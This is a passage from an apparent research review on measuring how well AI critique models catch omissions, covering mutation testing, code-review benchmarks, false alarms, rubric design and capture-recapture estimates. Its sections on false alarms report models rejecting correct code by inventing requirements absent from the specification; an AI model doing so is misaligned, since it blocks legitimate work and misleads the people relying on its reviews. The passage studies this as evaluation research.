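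A standard can require authors to describe the control groups they used, but it can't easily settle which ones they needed, because that depends on what they claim. Suppose a study finds that people who spend ten minutes a day writing about things they are grateful for sleep better than people who write nothing. If the authors claim that gratitude improves sleep, they need a group that writes about something neutral, because writing itself might help. If they claim only that the exercise as a whole works better than no exercise, they may not need that group.

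Even if we required every causal claim to have a comparison in which only the supposed cause differs, referees would still have to decide what the paper claims, which alternative explanations are plausible and whether the extra experiment is worth running. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls for a similar reason, and Xi and colleagues excluded missing ablations because such omissions don't immediately invalidate a paper.

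One alternative is to use referees' judgements as the answer key. For *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected 350 conference submissions whose referees had asked for specific ablations. One task tests models only on these naturally occurring omissions. A model reads a submission and proposes two missing ablations, and other models check whether they match the referees' requests. The best model's average recall was 45% across this task and a second one, in which models predict the ablations that authors did run.

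Authors accepted the referees' requests for ablations in 41 of the 50 papers that Abramovich and Chechik checked, which gives the answer key some support. But authors who want their paper published have a strong reason to run whatever a referee asks for, so their agreement doesn't show that the ablations were necessary. The key also lists only what those referees thought of, so a model that proposes a better experiment gets no credit.

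Abramovich and Chechik also noticed a trade-off between the two tasks. Qwen 3.5 kept close to the text and was good at predicting the authors' own ablations but poor at finding missing ones. Llama 3.1 overlooked more details and showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that finding a missing experiment requires thinking beyond what the paper describes, but they base this explanation on a close reading of only ten papers.

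## Inserted bugs compared with real ones in code review

Benchmarks for code reviewers often use deliberately inserted bugs. Their scores reflect performance in real reviews only if these bugs resemble the ones programmers make by accident. Software engineers asked whether inserted bugs resemble real ones long before language models could review code, because they use inserted bugs to evaluate their tests.

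### Mutants and the faults they stand in for

In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a `>` turned into `>=` or a deleted statement. Each copy is a *mutant*, and each type of change is a *mutation operator*. The developers run their tests on every mutant. The tests have caught the change if at least one fails, but may have a gap if they all pass.

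This is worth doing only if tests that catch mutants also catch real faults. A real fault is *coupled* to a set of mutants if a test that catches all of them also catches the fault.

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) looked for coupling between mutants and 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. They started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and kept those where they could reproduce the fault and separate the fix from other edits. For each fault, they compared two sets of tests that were identical except that one included a test that exposes the fault. They counted the fault as coupled if the set with that test also caught more mutants.

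Suppose an online shop should give pensioners 10% off and members another 5%, but the programmer forgot the members' discount. The only existing test uses a 30-year-old non-member. After a complaint, a developer adds the missing discount and a test in which a 70-year-old member gets 15% off. Deleting the pensioners' discount from the corrected program then creates a mutant. The old test still passes on this mutant but the new one fails, so the original bug, the forgotten members' discount, is coupled to the mutant.

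Of the 357 real faults, 73% were coupled to mutants from common operators, and another 10% would have needed a new or stronger operator. The remaining 17% were not coupled to any mutants, which the team treats as an inherent limit of the method.

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, got a similar result for 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For 1,043 of them (70%), the tool would have produced a mutant that the existing tests missed and the tests added with the fix caught. The team then inspected 50 of the other 459 bugs:

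- For 14, an existing operator was too weak. The deletion operator, for instance, skipped `return` and `break` statements.
- For 13, an operator was missing. Many of these bugs involved wrong names, and operators that swap names can quadruple the number of mutants.
- For 23, no obvious operator existed. These included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in a higher-level specification.

The rate also depends on how strictly one defines coupling. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) measured coupling on a graded scale for 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults, and only about half of the faults had a strongly coupled mutant.

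None of these figures measures how well a reviewer's recall on mutants predicts recall on real bugs. Results for tests may not apply to reviewers, who read the code rather than run it. Even for tests, catching mutants is only loosely related to catching real bugs. A developer who saw the mutant in the shop example might add a test for a 70-year-old non-member, which would catch the mutant but not the forgotten members' discount. Similarly, a reviewer may notice that the pensioners' discount is missing but never think of the members' discount.

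We can't assume that inserted bugs are always easier to catch than real ones, because it also matters who inserts them. Andrews (2005) concluded that automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder for tests to detect. The bugs that contractors planted by hand for CriticGPT were also harder to catch than the naturally occurring ones.

### What deletion can plant

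Automatically inserted bugs can include omissions. Google's tool has five mutation operators, and the one that removes blocks of statements produced most of the coupled mutants, partly because it produces the most mutants overall. Its mutants aren't necessarily more likely to be coupled than those of the other operators. But a tester can use it to insert omissions in bulk, and many of them have some connection to bugs that mattered.

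The usual filters then remove some of the most interesting mutants. Google's tool doesn't mutate logging statements, because developers find such mutants unhelpful. People who build benchmarks from mutants also often keep only those that make a test fail, because the failure proves that the bug is real. A migration script without its backup line would normally still pass its tests, so they would discard that mutant.

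As with the contractors' edits for CriticGPT, a deletion can't remove something the author never wrote. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes a program that checks bundles of evidence, for example by recomputing the headline numbers from the files. The program had 112 statements that reject a bad bundle. Hill deleted them one at a time, and the tests and a collection of tampered bundles missed 75 of the deletions. Hill then added tests until they caught every such deletion, by which time the program had 146 such statements.

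That same version still accepted a bundle in which a file was only a link to a file outside the bundle. An outside engineer found the problem, and the proposed fix adds two rejection statements. Deleting statements could not have exposed the problem, because the program had never had a check for such links. Hill measured only one program, which Hill had also written.

### Real and synthetic bugs in the same designs

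The most direct comparison of inserted and real bugs for language-model reviewers comes from hardware. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on short modules of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each item has a specification, a correct module and a buggy one. The model sees the specification and one module, and has to say whether the module is correct.

Mahmud had two buggy versions of each of 42 designs. One contained a real bug, made by a language model trying to write the module, and the other contained a synthetic bug, made by a mutation operator. The table shows how many of each the reviewers missed.

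| Reviewers | Real bugs missed | Synthetic bugs missed |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 42 (21.4%) | 4 of 42 (9.5%) |
| The other eleven | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |

The models missed real bugs about three times as often as inserted ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out as a single oddity, whereas a bug written by a model sits in code that the model generated to look right. The difference in miss rates is statistically significant in Mahmud's analysis, but the 504 reviews cover only 42 designs, and a few hard designs could account for many of the misses.

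The gap is small in absolute terms. Recall was 98.2% on synthetic bugs and 94.4% on real ones, so a tester who used only synthetic bugs would have overestimated recall on real ones by 3.8 points. This is reassuring for short modules with a complete specification, but it is weaker evidence about a large codebase where many requirements are unwritten.

The comparison also doesn't test omissions specifically. The six operators swap or flip parts of the code or change a number by one, and none deletes anything. The real bugs aren't labeled for missing code. Some of the 28 missed bugs may have been omissions, but the extra difficulty could equally come from wrong logic that looks plausible.

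A reviewer can also get credit in this test for calling a buggy module buggy for the wrong reason, without finding the bug. Mahmud therefore had two models check the explanations behind 1,309 correct verdicts on the main set of 114 designs, with a third model to settle disagreements. Of these explanations, 94% named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy modules buggy and explained only 41% of them correctly. In one module, the reset took effect immediately although the specification required it to wait for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module because of a legal piece of syntax, and neither mentioned the reset.

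Real bugs need checking as much as planted ones do. Six of the original "buggy" modules had sound logic and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of all the bugs counted as missed.

### Benchmarks made from bug fixes

A tester can avoid inserted bugs by collecting bugs that programmers found and fixed, then asking a reviewer to find each one in the change that introduced it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* with a benchmark called CRBugBench, which has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two private repositories at one company.

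Human reviewers pointed out half of the open-source bugs before the developers merged the changes. The other half were reported and fixed after the merge. The reviewing agent gets a copy of the repository and the proposed change, but isn't told that there is a bug. It writes a ranked list of findings, and three models vote on whether any finding matches the known bug.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, included the known bug in its top five findings in 79.6% of cases where the bug had been found before merging and 64.2% of cases where it had been found afterwards. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, scored 59.1% and 36.4%. These agents can evidently find real bugs, and their scores are rising quickly.

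Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores in *CR-Bench-v2*. They converted a well-known set of Python bug fixes into 584 review tasks and tested nine systems on a subset of 174. The best two, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known bugs. Most of their systems saw only the changed lines and couldn't use tools, whereas the agents in CRBugBench could search the whole repository and run code. The models also differ, so we can't tell from the scores which set of bugs is harder.

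For omissions, the more important question is which bugs got into each benchmark and what labels they have.

| Type of omission | CRBugBench | CR-Bench-v2 (174 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check | Possible, but no label | Mixed with wrong logic among 144 "structural" bugs |
| Missing test | Filter removes review comments about tests | No tasks in the category for test bugs |
| Unimplemented requirement | Filter removes issues that ask for new features | Mixed with wrong and unwanted features in a category of 7 |

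Neither benchmark has a separate recall figure for omissions. The closest is the category of seven bugs in CR-Bench-v2, of which GPT-5.2 found none. But a reviewer with a true recall of 33% would still miss all seven about 6% of the time, and Pereira and colleagues draw no conclusions from groups this small. Some of the seven may also be wrong or unwanted features rather than omissions.

Their answer key may also hide omissions. A model, prompted to provide code snippets that show "the problematic pattern", wrote the description of each bug, so a description of a missing check would tend to quote the line that goes wrong without the check.

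Yang and colleagues found that, with other factors held constant, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times higher if it was visible in the changed lines than if the reviewer needed project knowledge, other files or a test run. The odds were also 1.9 times higher for severe bugs than for minor ones. The agents did worse on the private repositories, where only 22.8% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source ones.

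However, whether a bug is visible in the changed lines is a poor guide to whether it is an omission. A missing null check can be obvious from those lines, while a wrong constant may look fine until the reviewer opens another file. Still, the omission of a safeguard that the project requires, but that appears nowhere in the change, would normally fall into the harder group.

One failure in CRBugBench looks like an unimplemented requirement. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the description and a code comment both stated the intended behaviour, but the code didn't implement it. Every model that reviewed the change approved the faulty condition, apparently treating the description and comment as evidence that the code worked as intended.

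Both benchmarks have one known bug per task, so a correct comment about any other problem doesn't count toward recall. Pereira and colleagues credit such comments in a separate usefulness score, but that score depends heavily on which model is the judge. For the same comments by GPT-5-mini, one judge rated 37% useful and another 96%. The three judges differed much less on how often those comments found the known bug, with figures from 21% to 26%. As in the studies of scientific papers, model judges agree far more when they have an answer key.

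### Bugs that nobody found or fixed

An answer key made from fixes contains only flaws that people noticed. If people fix 20 of a codebase's 50 omissions and 40 of its 50 commissions, the key will list those 60 flaws. A critique model that finds exactly those 60 will have perfect recall on the key, but it will have found only 40% of the omissions.

CRBugBench is better protected against this than CriticGPT's set of human-detected bugs, because half of its bugs got past the original reviewers. That half can include missing safeguards that reviewers overlooked but whose absence later caused problems for users. However, somebody still has to notice a symptom, and Yang and colleagues drop reports that describe no faulty behaviour.

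The method for tracing bugs probably removes more omissions. To find the change that introduced a bug, the team takes the lines that the fix deleted or modified and looks up the previous change to them in the version history. This works for wrong lines and for many missing null checks, since wrapping a line in an `if` usually changes its indentation, which counts as a modification. But a fix that inserts a backup step between two correct lines modifies neither, so there is nothing to trace. CR-Bench-v2 traces its bugs in a similar way.

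These benchmarks can therefore contain localisable omissions but hardly any of the other type. The missing backup could get into CRBugBench through the first half, if a reviewer wrote "there is no backup" and the author added one before merging. Nobody has counted how many such cases the benchmark has. Its open-source tasks are public, so someone could record which fixes add something that was missing, as IBM's old defect labels did.

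### Correct code that reviewers reject

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and object that something is missing when nobody required it. In the main test of RTLReviewBench, the twelve models missed the bug in 59 of 1,368 reviews of buggy modules, but rejected the module in 325 of 1,368 reviews of correct ones. The false-alarm rate ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

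Mahmud read the rejections and found that the common causes were misapplied Verilog rules, objections to legal syntax, and requirements about timing, reset style or coding conventions that weren't in the specification. For five of the models, about a third of the 86 wrong rejections concerned timing, resets and similar conventions.

A critique model can misjudge what the work should contain by inventing a requirement or by overlooking one. The same model can easily do both, so a high false-alarm rate doesn't imply that it is thorough about real omissions.

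Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the same tendency in ordinary Python. They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The models often rejected correct solutions, and did so more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. Perhaps asking for these implies that the code has faults. The dataset labels each bug by type, including missing logic, so one could calculate recall separately for that kind of omission.

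The order of verdict and reasoning may explain why this seems to conflict with Mahmud's finding that reasoning reduces false alarms. Jin and Chen prompt for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. Mahmud tried both orders with three of the models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning after the verdict didn't help on average. Asking for it before the verdict reduced GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate from 58.8% to 19.3%.

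With that improvement, GPT-4.1 also went from missing 1.8% of the bugs to missing 8.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini went from 2.6% to 14.0%. Part of the gain for these two models came from being more willing to approve code in general. But Gemma 4 31B's false-alarm rate fell from 38.6% to 15.8%, and it missed no more bugs than before.

Some apparent false alarms are also correct. All twelve models rejected one module that the answer key listed as correct. The models had correctly interpreted the specification's table of required outputs. The reference module gave the wrong output for one entry, and its tests had never detected the error.

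## How to build a benchmark that measures recall of omissions

Benchmarks made from bug fixes leave out most missing safeguards because their makers start from lines that somebody later changed. To measure recall of omissions, a tester has to start from what the work should contain. For the five-step migration plan (stop writes to the database, back it up, copy the customer records, check the row counts, switch the application over), the tester has to decide which steps the plan needs before making flawed copies of it.

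### What makes an absence a flaw

A requirement can come from several places, and an answer key that relies on only one of them will lack certain omissions.

| Source of the requirement | Example for the migration plan | What the key will lack |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | Meeting notes say that the support desk must know the time of the switch | Anything nobody mentioned at the meeting |
| Specification or company rule | Nobody may change the live database without first backing it up | Safeguards that the rule's authors forgot or took for granted, such as a rollback plan |
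| Published standard | A general checklist for database changes | Needs peculiar to this company's systems |
| Failing test | In a rehearsal, the application can't read the new table because no step grants it access | Safeguards that matter only when something goes wrong |
| Later incident | The copy corrupts some records and nobody can restore them | Omissions that happened to do no harm |
| Independent expert lists | Three database engineers each write down what the plan needs | Anything all three overlook |

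A written rule is the most certain evidence that an omission is a flaw. If the company's rules require a backup, a plan without one is indisputably flawed. An incident is weaker evidence than it seems, because hindsight can make a step look obligatory when no sensible engineer would have asked for it. The tester should therefore show the plan to engineers who don't know what happened and ask whether it needed that step.

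People forget requirements even when they know they are writing an answer key. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 consultations for their benchmark and listed the facts that each note had to contain. A model later given only the transcripts found 13 important facts missing from seven of those lists. Most of the missing facts were advice about when to seek further help, or relevant symptoms that the patient had denied.

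An answer key taken from one reviewer's findings can't measure recall of anything that reviewer missed. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) measures how many security flaws language models find, using the findings of Snyk's own code scanner as the key. The scanner therefore scores 100% on every type of flaw, and a model's recall doesn't rise if it finds something the scanner missed. An engineer would likewise score 100% against a key made from their own complaints about migration plans.

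For the migration plan, the company's rule settles the backup. The rollback plan needs another source, and expert lists are the obvious one.

### Expert lists and rubrics

Engineers should write their lists from the task alone, because if they see the finished plan first, they may just list what it contains. The tester then pools the lists and has every engineer rate every item as required, optional or unnecessary. The ratings are needed because an item on only one list may be something the other engineers would have accepted at once. If one engineer writes "rollback plan" and the other two rate it as required, it belongs in the key. If they disagree, the tester can exclude the item from scoring, so that a critique model neither gains nor loses points by mentioning it.

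The ratings take a lot of expert time. For the medical-advice benchmark by Wu and colleagues, three physicians rated each of 4,249 actions, for a total of 12,747 ratings. A physician on Fox's team completed 70 varied checking tasks in 58 minutes, or about 50 seconds each. At that pace, the ratings would take one person about 176 hours, not counting writing the cases. The tasks differ, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

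A tester can save some of this work by reusing a *rubric*, a list of criteria that somebody has already written for grading answers. HealthBench, the collection of medical conversations that DeLucia and colleagues used, comes with checklists from clinicians. A rubric for migration plans might include "backs up the database before copying" and "explains how to return to the old table". To turn it into an answer key, the tester would:

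1. grade a set of existing plans against the rubric
2. record the criteria that each plan fails to meet because something is missing
3. give the plans to the critique model without the rubric
4. count how many of the recorded items the model names.

These omissions occur naturally, which is a large advantage. But people usually write rubrics to rank answers, so some criteria may describe an excellent plan instead of an acceptable one. The tester should keep only the criteria that experts consider required. The tester should also check the grading, because a grader may mark an item as missing when the plan implies it. The rubric itself can also leave out required items, as any list can.

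Models can write rubrics cheaply, but they invent requirements, as they did for Verilog modules. Chen and colleagues filtered model-written test suites by discarding any that rejected a solution already known to be correct. Before filtering, the suites rejected 58% to 92% of correct solutions. The filter discarded most suites, but for most of the models, the remaining suites rejected 5% or fewer of correct solutions.

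The same filter would work for a rubric. The tester grades several plans that engineers consider sound and rechecks any criterion that a plan fails. The plans should come from different authors, because Chen's team had partly tested suites on solutions in a familiar style. When the team switched to solutions by other model families, one model's surviving suites wrongly rejected 6.4% of them, up from 1.0%. However, the filter can only catch invented requirements. A rubric that never mentions rollback will pass every sound plan, so the filter won't show that the rubric is incomplete.

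### Deleting, collecting or withholding

Once the requirements are settled, the tester needs plans that fail to meet them. Deleting a required part of a plan gives the most certainty, because the tester knows exactly what is missing and has the intact original for comparison. But, as with CriticGPT's tampered programs, this method can't reproduce cases where the author never wrote something required, such as a rollback plan.

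Collected omissions are the most realistic. The tester gathers plans that people or models wrote for real tasks and compares them with the expert lists to find what is missing. How certain the tester can be that something is missing depends on the lists and on whoever does the comparing. There is also no complete version of the plan to use as a control unless somebody repairs it.

In a third method, which falls between these two, the tester withholds a requirement while the plan is being written and restores it for the review. Suppose a model writes a hundred plans from a task description that leaves out the rule requiring a backup. If 70 of the plans include a backup anyway, the other 30 have an omission once the rule is restored. Nobody has cut anything out of those 30, so they contain no awkward gap. To get a matching plan without the omission, the tester can show the author the rule,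 ask for a revision, and check that nothing else has changed.

The 30 plans are also a useful selection because the author didn't think of a backup unprompted when writing them. A critique model with similar habits may not think of one either, and a supervisor would want to know that. But the method is fair only if the reviewer receives the rule or could be expected to know it. For instance, a reviewer couldn't guess a rule that every plan must quote a ticket number.

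A good benchmark would include omissions created by deletion and at least one of the other kinds, and report recall separately for each. If a model finds 80% of the deleted backups but only 40% of the backups that authors left out on their own, its score on deletions is a poor guide to real use.

### Removing the item and hiding the gap

Deleting step 2 and renumbering the rest may leave references to the backup elsewhere in the plan. Suppose step 4 of the full version ends with "if the counts differ, restore the backup", and the introduction allows 20 minutes for making the backup. A reviewer could find the omission from either reference without knowing the rule.

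Removing the remarks can create a second omission. If the tester deletes the instruction in step 4, the plan no longer explains what to do when the counts differ. It is easier to prepare the clean twin first. The tester can change step 4 of the original to "if the counts differ, stop and call the database team", confirm that only step 2 still mentions the backup, and then delete step 2.

In the clinical-note experiment, 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely failed, so someone has to verify each one. Fox and colleagues checked four things, which carry over directly to the plan:

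- The item is absent everywhere, including in paraphrase.
- Every deleted passage was about that item.
- The plan still contains everything else it contained before.
- It reads like a plan that never had the item.

The checkers should see the two versions of the plan but not the rule. When Fox's team supplied the transcript with the note, a model rejected deletions because the fact still appeared in the transcript. The team also used models from two developers, which disagreed on 36 of the 126 complete removals, most often because one model counted a surviving fragment as still expressing the fact.

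Even if a damaged plan reads naturally, its length can reveal that a step is missing. If every flawed plan has four steps and every clean one has five, a model could identify the flawed plans by counting steps. To prevent this, the tester can delete an inessential step, such as an announcement to staff, from some of the clean plans.

Fox and colleagues spent about $200 on 277 attempts, using models to map the facts, delete them and check the results. Of those attempts, 185 produced usable pairs, at roughly a dollar each, not counting the cost of building the answer key.

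Real documents contain repetition, so a benchmark with no surviving traces of the deleted material would be unrepresentative too. The tester can also include a group of plans in which step 4 still mentions the backup, as long as they score that group separately.

### Comparison plans and legitimate absence

Recall on omissions means little without comparison items. A useful set for the backup contains six versions of the same plan.

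| Version | Step 2 | What the reviewer knows | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | Backs up the live database | This is the complete plan, and the rule applies | No complaint about the backup |
| Omission | Missing | The same | Names the missing backup |
| Commission | Backs up the test database | The same | Names the wrong database |
| Not required | Missing | The plan is for a disposable copy with invented records | No complaint about the backup |
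| Excerpt | Missing | These are selected steps from a longer plan | At most, asks whether a backup exists |
| Narrower scope | Missing | These are all of the application team's steps, and the database team has its own plan | At most, asks whether the database team makes a backup |

The commission flaw and the omission concern the same step, and both leave the live database without a backup. A difference in recall between the two versions therefore can't come from one flaw being more dangerous. In the clinical-note benchmark, which lacked this control, commissions were more often critical than omissions.

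The last three versions have the same steps as the version with the omission, but in these the missing step isn't a flaw, or at least the reviewer can't tell that it is. A model that writes "there is no backup" whenever the steps don't include one will be right about the omission and wrong about the other three versions.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem, CROWN-QA, which they describe in *When Absence Is Evidence*. One of their examples asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none containing that phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 search results, or the complete list for the main track only, the answer is unknown. In general, a missing item justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete and covers everything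 the question is about.

A model can make two opposite errors. *Over-closure* is answering "no" when the evidence leaves the matter open, and *under-closure* is answering "unknown" when the evidence settles it. With a plain prompt, three fairly small models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5) had over-closure rates of 37% to 76% and under-closure rates of 1% to 22%.

The models did worst when only the type of source showed that the evidence was partial. Under the four main prompts, they recognised this in at most 28% of cases. Telling a model to prefer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced over-closure with under-closure. Qwen's over-closure fell from 27% to 13%, but its under-closure rose from 13% to 31%.

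Questions in CROWN-QA name the item, whereas a critique model has to mention the backup unprompted. Larger models may also do better. But the results are a good reason to include excerpts in a benchmark, since supervisors often show a reviewer only part of a project.

Min and colleagues also score their items in pairs that differ only in how much the evidence covers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A tester can pair the complete plan with the excerpt in the same way. A model that always reports a missing backup then scores zero, as does a model that never reports one. The tester also has to decide in advance whether a question earns credit on the complete plan. "Please confirm that the database team makes a backup" is a helpful comment on an excerpt, but on a complete plan it is a weaker finding than "this plan has no backup".

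Each plan in the main test should have only one planted flaw. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) planted between one and nine security flaws in each program and found that recall fell as the number rose. On C programs, for example, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws when there was one per file and 46% when there were nine. If damaged plans had several omissions but only one commission, recall on omissions might look low because the model stopped early. Real plans often have several flaws, so a separate test with more flaws per plan is also worth running.

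### Three ways to prompt the reviewer

A model can miss the backup because it never looks for missing steps, because it doesn't think of a backup, or because it misreads the plan. To tell these apart, the tester runs the same plans under three prompts, each in a fresh session:

- *Open review*: the model receives the task and the plan, with a general request to point out problems.
- *Directed review*: the prompt also asks whether anything is missing.
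- *Checklist review*: the model receives a list of items and decides whether the plan contains each one.

Suppose a model finds 20% of the missing backups in open review, 45% in directed review and 95% with a checklist, at similar false-alarm rates. It can read the plan well enough, but it often doesn't look for omissions, or doesn't report them, unless the prompt mentions them. Its main problem is that it often doesn't think of the backup without the checklist. Another model might score 20%, 22% and 40%. Asking that model about omissions hardly helps, and even with the checklist it fails to notice 60% of the missing backups.

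The three scores are also useful for different purposes. Open review is closest to how people normally use a critique model, so its score should be the main result. The checklist score is relevant to a company that plans to supply a good checklist, but quoting it for a model that will work without one would be misleading.

A checklist gives away the answer if it contains only the missing item. It should list perhaps ten things, most of which the plan contains, and one or two that don't apply. The clean twin should come with the same list. The company's rule should appear with all three prompts or with none, because the rule itself acts as a short checklist.

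The quality of the checklist also affects the result. In experiments by Fox and colleagues, a judge that checked each note against about 25 items drawn from the transcript had a paired discrimination of 0.647 on omissions, while one that checked about 62 facts reached 0.817. On a different set of notes, though, about 39 facts worked roughly as well as 62, so extra length seems to stop helping once the list is reasonably complete. A benchmark should publish its checklists with its scores.

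### Scoring the critiques

Critique models often write comments that would apply to any plan. Suppose a tester has 40 plans that omit the backup, 40 that omit the row-count check, and 80 complete versions of the same plans. Critic A makes specific comments. Critic B makes the same comments but adds "this plan needs more tests" under every plan. Critic C is better than A at finding omissions. A lenient grader counts B's remark about tests as a match for the missing row-count check, because that check is a kind of test.

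| Critic | Backups credited | Row-count checks credited | Recall, lenient grading | Recall when the critic must name the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| B | 16 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 70.0% | 37.5% |
| C | 22 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 52.5% | 52.5% |

The lenient grader ranks B first, although B found nothing that A missed. If the tester counted "needs more tests" as a complaint about the clean plans, B would have a higher false-alarm rate than A. But graders often treat such remarks as harmless suggestions, and then the two rates would look the same.

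The safest remedy is to require the critique to name the missing item. A practical test is whether an engineer with only the comment and the plan would know what to add. "There is no backup" passes, and so does "if the copy goes wrong, you can't get the old data back, so save it first". "Consider data safety" fails. To keep the grader from crediting vague comments, the tester can give it the comment and a list of possible omissions, such as a missing backup, rollback plan and row-count check, and ask which one, if any, the comment names.

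Recall also needs to be measured under a fixed limit on false alarms, because a judge can detect more errors just by flagging more texts. Fox and colleagues gave a judge 300 clinical texts, about half of which contained a wrong statement, and compared two prompts. One prompt added a request to check for completeness, although none of the texts had omissions planted in them. With that request, detection rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but false alarms rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the team set each cut-off to allow 10% false alarms, the judge detected equally many errors with both prompts, so the request had made it flag more texts without making it better at telling which ones contained errors.

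If the critique model gives each comment a confidence score, the tester can choose a cut-off on one set of clean plans and apply it to another. Fifty clean plans are too few for a 10% limit on false alarms, since five false alarms among 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%. With 20 among 200, the range is about 7% to 15%. Six versions of one plan share most of their text, so a benchmark needs many different plans, and the tester should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole plans, with all their versions, instead of single versions.

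If a model gives no usable confidence scores, the benchmark can instead limit the number of comments, for example to three per plan, ranked by importance. A generic remark then uses up one of the three. Without a limit, a ranking can reflect how many issues each model raises, as Litvak's ranking of AI reviewers largely did. The model must be allowed to make fewer than three comments, or none, so that it doesn't have to invent complaints about clean plans.

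The tester should report recall separately for omissions and commissions, and break each down by severity. The severity rubric from the clinical-note experiment adapts easily to plans. A missing backup is critical because it removes a safety net, while a missing note of who approved the plan is probably supporting because it weakens the record. An independent clinician who applied the rubric to 12 errors in clinical notes gave nine of them the same grade as the models did, and the other three differed by one grade.

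### Estimating the omissions nobody listed

An answer key for naturally occurring omissions may be incomplete. The total number of omissions can be estimated with *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For omissions, two reviewers' lists can take the place of the two catches.

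Suppose two engineers separately review a batch of real migration plans. One finds 12 omissions, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second engineer found half of what the first one did. If those 12 omissions are typical, she found half of all the omissions, and her 10 imply a total of about 20:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each engineer found and m is the number they both found. Together they have seen 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain. With small numbers statisticians often prefer Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 19.4. Its usual 95% interval extends up to about 25, and at the lower end it includes the possibility that the engineers have already seen everything.

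Software engineers have long used this method for inspections. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces it to Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's list of defects as a capture. They applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs, but couldn't check the estimates because nobody knew the true number of defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes how managers can use the estimate to decide whether to continue an inspection, and says that a good estimate takes at least four inspectors.

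The weak point is the assumption that the 12 omissions are typical. Suppose there are really 30 omissions, 10 obvious and 20 obscure. The first engineer finds eight of the obvious ones and four of the obscure ones, and the second finds seven and three. Even if they work independently within each group, we should expect them to share about

8 × 7/10 + 4 × 3/20 = 5.6 + 0.6 = 6.2

omissions. They will therefore report 12 and 10 with about six in common, exactly as before, and the formula will again give 20. But 14 omissions remain unseen instead of four, and the true total lies outside the 95% interval.

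The estimate is too low because both engineers tend to find the same obvious omissions, which makes their lists overlap more than their overall ability would suggest. More elaborate versions can allow for this to some extent. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) distinguishes four, according to whether bugs differ in how easy they are to find and whether reviewers differ in skill. No version can count omissions that every reviewer is certain to miss, because they never appear in the data. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses a related estimate by Chao for a different purpose, likewise notes that the estimate gives a minimum and covers only what the same sampling process could still find. The seven omissions that all of Litvak's systems missed would be invisible to any estimate based on those systems.

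Adding a different kind of source may help more than adding similar reviewers. Theodoro (2026) tested this in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, using software logs for which the true number of actions was known. Two of the logs lost records during the same outages. The 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs when the estimate used those two logs alone, but in 269 when it also used a record of the system's final state. Two critique models built on the same base model would therefore be a poor choice of sources. For migration plans, incident reports might be a useful addition, since they can expose safeguards that no engineer thought of.

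Theodoro also found that the estimate can fail without warning. In a simulation, the logs lost slightly more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. At one setting, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet was hardly wider than before.

The lists need careful matching too. One engineer might write "no backup" and the other "no way to recover lost records". The second phrase could mean a missing backup or a missing rollback plan. If the tester wrongly treats two such pairs as matches, m rises from six to eight and the estimate falls to 15, which is fewer than the 16 omissions the engineers actually found. If the tester misses two real matches, m falls to four and the estimate rises to 30. Complaints that aren't real omissions also distort the result, so experts have to remove them before the tester counts the overlap.

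Capture-recapture also can't remove the answer key's bias from a recall score. Suppose the first reviewer is a critique model and the second is an engineer. The model found 12 of an estimated 20 omissions, so its recall is 60%. It also found six of the engineer's 10, which is 60% as well. The two figures always match because the method estimates the total by setting n₁/N equal to m/n₂. Using that estimate is therefore the same as using the engineer's list as the answer key, and it relies on the same assumption that her list is typical.

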